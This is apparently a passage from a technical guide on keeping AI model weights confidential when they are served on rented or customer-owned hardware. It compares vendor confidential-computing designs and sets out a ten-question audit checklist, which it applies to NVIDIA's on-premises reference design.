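| Motion alarm | Misses it, because the technician is allowed in the room |
| Camera | Records it, but helps only if somebody watches the recording |
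| Lid switch with its own battery | Records it, if the log goes to another team |
| Enclosure that erases its secrets | Stops it, but no such product exists for GPU servers |
| Electrical monitoring of the memory bus | Might record it, but remains unproven on servers |
| Attestation and location checks | Miss it, because the CPU is genuine and in the right building |
| CloakLM | Misses it, because the attack targets the CPU's memory |
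| No key after unexplained downtime | Stops the theft, though not the visit |

The last measure is the rule, described earlier, that the broker refuses a server after unexplained downtime until someone has looked inside it. With this rule, the technician's visit achieves only an outage.

A patient technician who wanted to tamper with the server would wait for scheduled maintenance, when downtime wouldn't raise suspicion. After every maintenance visit, someone who didn't do the work therefore has to carry out the same inspection before the broker sends the key.

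## Judging a deployment's claim to protect its model

A model owner who rents servers can rarely inspect them and often has to judge the provider by its documents. Many of these documents describe a TEE that protects someone else's secrets. For example, the AI company Cohere's *Security Model* for its encrypted hosting service, Model Vault Encrypted, sets the goal that the infrastructure provider, the model's supplier and Cohere itself can't read a customer's prompts or responses. That goal doesn't cover whether the infrastructure provider can copy the weights.

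### Protecting users' data and protecting weights

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by a security company and an AI developer, treats protecting users' prompts and protecting model weights as independent aims that need separate designs. A prompt comes from the user's device, encrypted so that only the TEE can read it, while the weights come from the developer's storage. If a host keeps a plaintext model file on its disk and copies it into a confidential virtual machine at start-up, the host's administrator can't read users' prompts but can copy the model file.

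Services that protect users also rely on two defences that do little for weights. They delete each request after answering it, so an intruder finds only current requests, but the weights stay loaded. They also prevent attackers from steering a chosen person's requests to a compromised server, a property Apple and Google call non-targetability. If 1,000 servers share the requests evenly, an attacker who breaks into one sees about 0.1% of them and can't choose whose. But if each server holds a complete copy of the model, the same attacker gets all the weights.

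Protecting the weights doesn't protect users either. A developer's serving program could keep the weights secret from the host and still log every prompt.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for a phone or laptop. It originally ran only on Apple's chips. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the service would also run on Google Cloud, using NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode, Intel CPUs with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. Apple promises that user data stays protected there, but the announcement includes no similar promise to hide the weights from Google, which helped build the models.

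Apple keeps the service's attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine that receives no outside input, and its devices trust only software that Apple has approved. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026) state in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* that Google protects the whole path from CPU to GPU. Neither company's announcement specifies whether traffic between GPUs is encrypted.

Outsiders can inspect more of this deployment than of most services. Apple promises to publish all binaries and give researchers access to live servers in a research mode, and Google says the two companies built an open-source host stack. A researcher could check whether the published software is designed to receive the weights in encrypted form.

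Apple also keeps a verifiable ledger of every Google Cloud machine in the service. For the most sensitive components, it requires attestation from two independent vendors' hardware, so a thief who stole an Intel signing key with TEE.fail should still be rejected for lacking the second vendor's evidence. These measures don't stop someone from tapping the memory of a machine on the ledger, and Google guards the building. Apple has described stronger measures for its own servers, quoted in Arcium's *Beyond Apple's Promises*: it photographs the components, seals the server, activates a tamper switch and checks the server again on arrival. The announcement of the Google Cloud version contains no such claim.

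Apple planned to phase in the protections during a preview in summer 2026 and to update its security guide later that year. In July, InfoQ's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute to Google Cloud for the First Time* (2026) still described a preview. An auditor should therefore ask which protections are now active.

### Google's Private AI Compute

Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models on Google's TPU chips, protects its ordinary servers with AMD's SEV-SNP. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes the TPU platform's protection as "comparable to a typical TEE". The servers check each other's attestation and encrypt the connections between them.

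Google holds all the keys for its Private AI Compute service. A user's phone encrypts data to a public key, and the matching private key stays in Google's internal Keystore. Keystore uses the private key for a server only after Borg Prime, Google's central task scheduler, has confirmed the server's attestation. In 2025, the security company NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing the service. In *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) concluded that the service gives users strong protection against malicious insiders, but that Google "as a whole organization" could still expose their data. The review covered the service's TPU platform but not its AMD-based one.

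Google publishes hashes of the service's programs, which let outsiders detect that a program has changed but not learn what it does. Google said it would later let experts inspect the attestation evidence. Trail of Bits, another security company, lists a September 2026 audit of the service's server-side memory. For physical security, Google cites memory encryption, its data-centre guards and servers "hardened against physical exfiltration".

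Pixel phones use the service, and Google both owns the model and hosts it. The ban on administrator access probably makes it harder for a Google insider to copy weights from a running server. Google's promises about the service don't cover the storage from which the server loads the weights.

### Anthropic's confidential inference design

Anthropic is one of the few frontier developers that have published a design meant to protect their own weights. In Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, a small program called the loader decrypts the weights and sends them to the accelerator. The loader runs in its own virtual machine, and the rest of the serving software, which changes often, never has access to the decrypted weights. The loader runs only programs signed by an automated build server, which checks that several engineers have reviewed the code.

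A key server releases the key to the weights after the machine's TPM, a security chip, has proved which software the machine started. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep such a key. The cloud provider's key service is the easiest to use, but an intruder with the developer's administrator account could get access to the weights with "a simple policy edit". A separate key server avoids this, but the developer has to build and secure it. The third option is to keep the key inside the TEE, as RAND requires from SL4 upward. This is difficult in virtual machines without permanent storage, because the key service has to run constantly and hold its keys in encrypted memory.

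Anthropic acknowledges that not all accelerators fully support confidential computing, and that ways of sharing encrypted host memory with them were not yet well established. It therefore relies on its compute providers to secure the building and the hypervisor. On an accelerator without its own TEE, the weights also cross the link from the CPU in plaintext, so a recorder like the one in the Hermes attack could copy them. The white paper leaves links between accelerators out of scope.

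The design would therefore protect the weights from someone who breaks into Anthropic's serving software, but not from a dishonest cloud operator. Anthropic describes the design as early research and says it is too soon to predict what the company will deploy. Anthropic is considering letting other parties check the code and run independent key servers.

### Closed weights on Amazon's servers

Amazon Bedrock sells access to other companies' models. According to LiteLLM's programming guide *Amazon Bedrock Mantle*, Bedrock's inference engine, Mantle, serves Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's closed weights therefore run on Amazon's hardware.

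AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* promises that no operator from AWS, the customer or the model's developer can access customer data. Prompts travel to Mantle over TLS, and AWS uses signed measurements from its NitroTPM security chip to check the services that handle weights. These checks should make it harder for an administrator to substitute a program that copies the model, but the main promise covers customer data, not model weights.

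In a conference presentation, AWS (2026) supports its claims about the underlying Nitro system with a public white paper, a contractual commitment to restrict operators' access, and a mathematical proof that its software isolates virtual machines from each other. The contract gives a developer grounds to sue after a theft, and the proof addresses software attacks that could lead to one. Neither prevents an insider from attaching a tap to a server's memory bus. A developer would also need to know who holds the key that decrypts the weights.

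### What developers say about their own weights

No frontier developer states in these documents that GPU confidential mode hides its production weights from the host. Companies have security reasons to keep such details private, so a developer could be using it this way without saying so.

There is some evidence of large deployments without rack-scale confidential computing. According to NVIDIA, OpenAI runs some of its most demanding inference, including for ChatGPT, on GB200 and GB300 racks at Google Cloud. These racks use Grace CPUs, and NVIDIA lists rack-scale confidential computing as unavailable with those CPUs, so OpenAI must be relying on other protections there.

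In 2026, Google offered a preview of Gemini models running on customers' premises. It has a stronger reason to use the technology there, because customers have physical access to the servers. Yet NVIDIA's description of the offer emphasises a benefit to the customer, which is that prompts and fine-tuning data stay encrypted.

Anthropic gives the clearest reason for not relying on confidential computing, which is that the hardware support is incomplete. Apple uses the technology but says it does not rely on it alone, partly because of side channels. NVIDIA writes in the introduction to a design for customers' premises that frontier labs currently protect their models by serving them through cloud APIs. This keeps weights off customers' machines but leaves them exposed to whoever runs the cloud servers.

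### Ten questions for an auditor

Even a carefully designed system can have serious gaps in its attestation. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, in a service that uses TEEs to run AI on encrypted messages. The service loaded some settings after the measurement, which could let a host insert its own code without changing the hash. It also trusted each machine's own report of its firmware version instead of the version in AMD's certificate, and its clients sent no fresh challenge. The attestation questions below cover errors like these.

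| Question | Evidence that would answer it | Sign of a weak answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Whose secret does the system protect, and from whom? | A threat model that names the weights and treats the host as an attacker | "Your data stays private", with no mention of weights |
| 2. Is the system in service in the form described? | A demonstration on production servers, with exact hardware and software versions | "Preview", "roadmap" or "designed to" |
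| 3. Who holds the weights' key, and who can change the release policy? | The key server's settings, list of administrators and log of changes | The host runs the key server, or one person can edit the policy |
| 4. Where do the weights exist in plaintext? | A diagram of their route from training to GPU memory, including backups | The diagram begins with the user's prompt |
| 5. Which links are encrypted? | A separate answer for PCIe, links between GPUs and the network | "End-to-end encryption", with no list of links |
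| 6. What does attestation measure, and who checks it? | Fresh reports that the owner has verified, and records of bad requests being refused | The host checks its own reports, or settings load after the measurement |
| 7. Which code can read the weights, and who reviewed it? | Source code, reviewers' signatures, and a build that others can reproduce exactly | Only a hash, or a single company that writes, builds and approves the code |
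| 8. Which machines and software versions can get the key? | A list of chip IDs and approved builds, with dates of removal | Any genuine chip, or old builds that still work |
| 9. Who can open the servers, and what happens afterwards? | Access logs, tamper records and inspections after maintenance | "World-class security", or physical attacks left out of scope |
| 10. What have outsiders tested? | A full report with its scope, exclusions and fixes | A certificate or summary that leaves out the TEE itself |

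Question 7 matters because someone who controls the build could add a few lines that send out the weights, even if the source code is clean. If the build is reproducible, the owner can compile the same source and compare the result with the program on the server. Question 8 covers retired software because an attacker might restart an old, still approved loader with a known flaw and use it to obtain the key.

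### Auditing a model on a customer's premises

NVIDIA has published a reference design for running closed models in customers' own buildings, with key management by the security company Fortanix. Suppose a developer wants to use it to run the 70 GB model from earlier sections at a bank. The tested servers have eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell cards with 96 GB each, so the model fits on one card. The table applies the ten questions to NVIDIA's documents.

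| Question | What the documents establish | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Whose secret | The design protects weights from the bank and its administrators, and the bank's data from the developer | Strong |
| 2. In service | It is a reference design with one detailed test configuration; some host systems need patched software | Ask for a demonstration |
| 3. Key | The developer sets the release policy, but the key goes to a key manager on the bank's premises | Weak unless the developer controls that key manager |
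| 4. Plaintext | Weights arrive encrypted, and the confidential virtual machine decrypts them | Clear, but the CPU's memory is exposed to a tap |
| 5. Links | Confidential mode encrypts PCIe, and NVIDIA says it also encrypts this card's memory | Good for one card; a larger model needs another check |
| 6. Attestation | A verifier sends a fresh challenge and checks the CPU, GPU and software | Good on paper; the developer should test refusals |
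| 7. Code | The developer builds, signs and secures the virtual machine's software | Strong for the developer, if its own review is sound |
| 8. Machines | Policy requires "approved hardware", without specifying a list of individual chips | Unclear; require a list of IDs |
| 9. Physical access | NVIDIA excludes physical attacks and side channels | Fails against the bank itself |
| 10. Outside tests | The tests establish that the components work together | No substitute for a security audit |

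A reviewer should first check where the key manager runs. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the developer uploads the key and its policy to a system on the customer's premises. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the design does not protect against a compromised key-release administrator. If the customer appoints that administrator, the customer could release the key to itself. The developer should run the key manager from its own building, or at least hold the only administrator accounts.

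The developer should also check which CPU the deployment uses. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* lists AMD's Milan processors as supported, but the developer should refuse these third-generation EPYC chips because researchers extracted their signing secrets using only software. The tested server uses the newer EPYC 9555, which belongs to AMD's Zen 5 family, so the developer should confirm that the faulty random-number instruction described earlier can't weaken the virtual machine's keys.

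Physical access is harder to fix. NVIDIA ends its description of the design by claiming "The model is secure", but the bank owns the building and can keep a server open for as long as it likes. The virtual machine has to decrypt the weights, so the bank could try to steal the key with an attack like TEE.fail while the model loads.

The developer could reasonably accept the design if it trusts the bank as an institution and mainly fears a rogue administrator or an intruder in the bank's network. If it thinks the bank itself might steal the model, it should either keep the weights in a building it controls and offer the bank access over the internet, or post its own guards beside the server.
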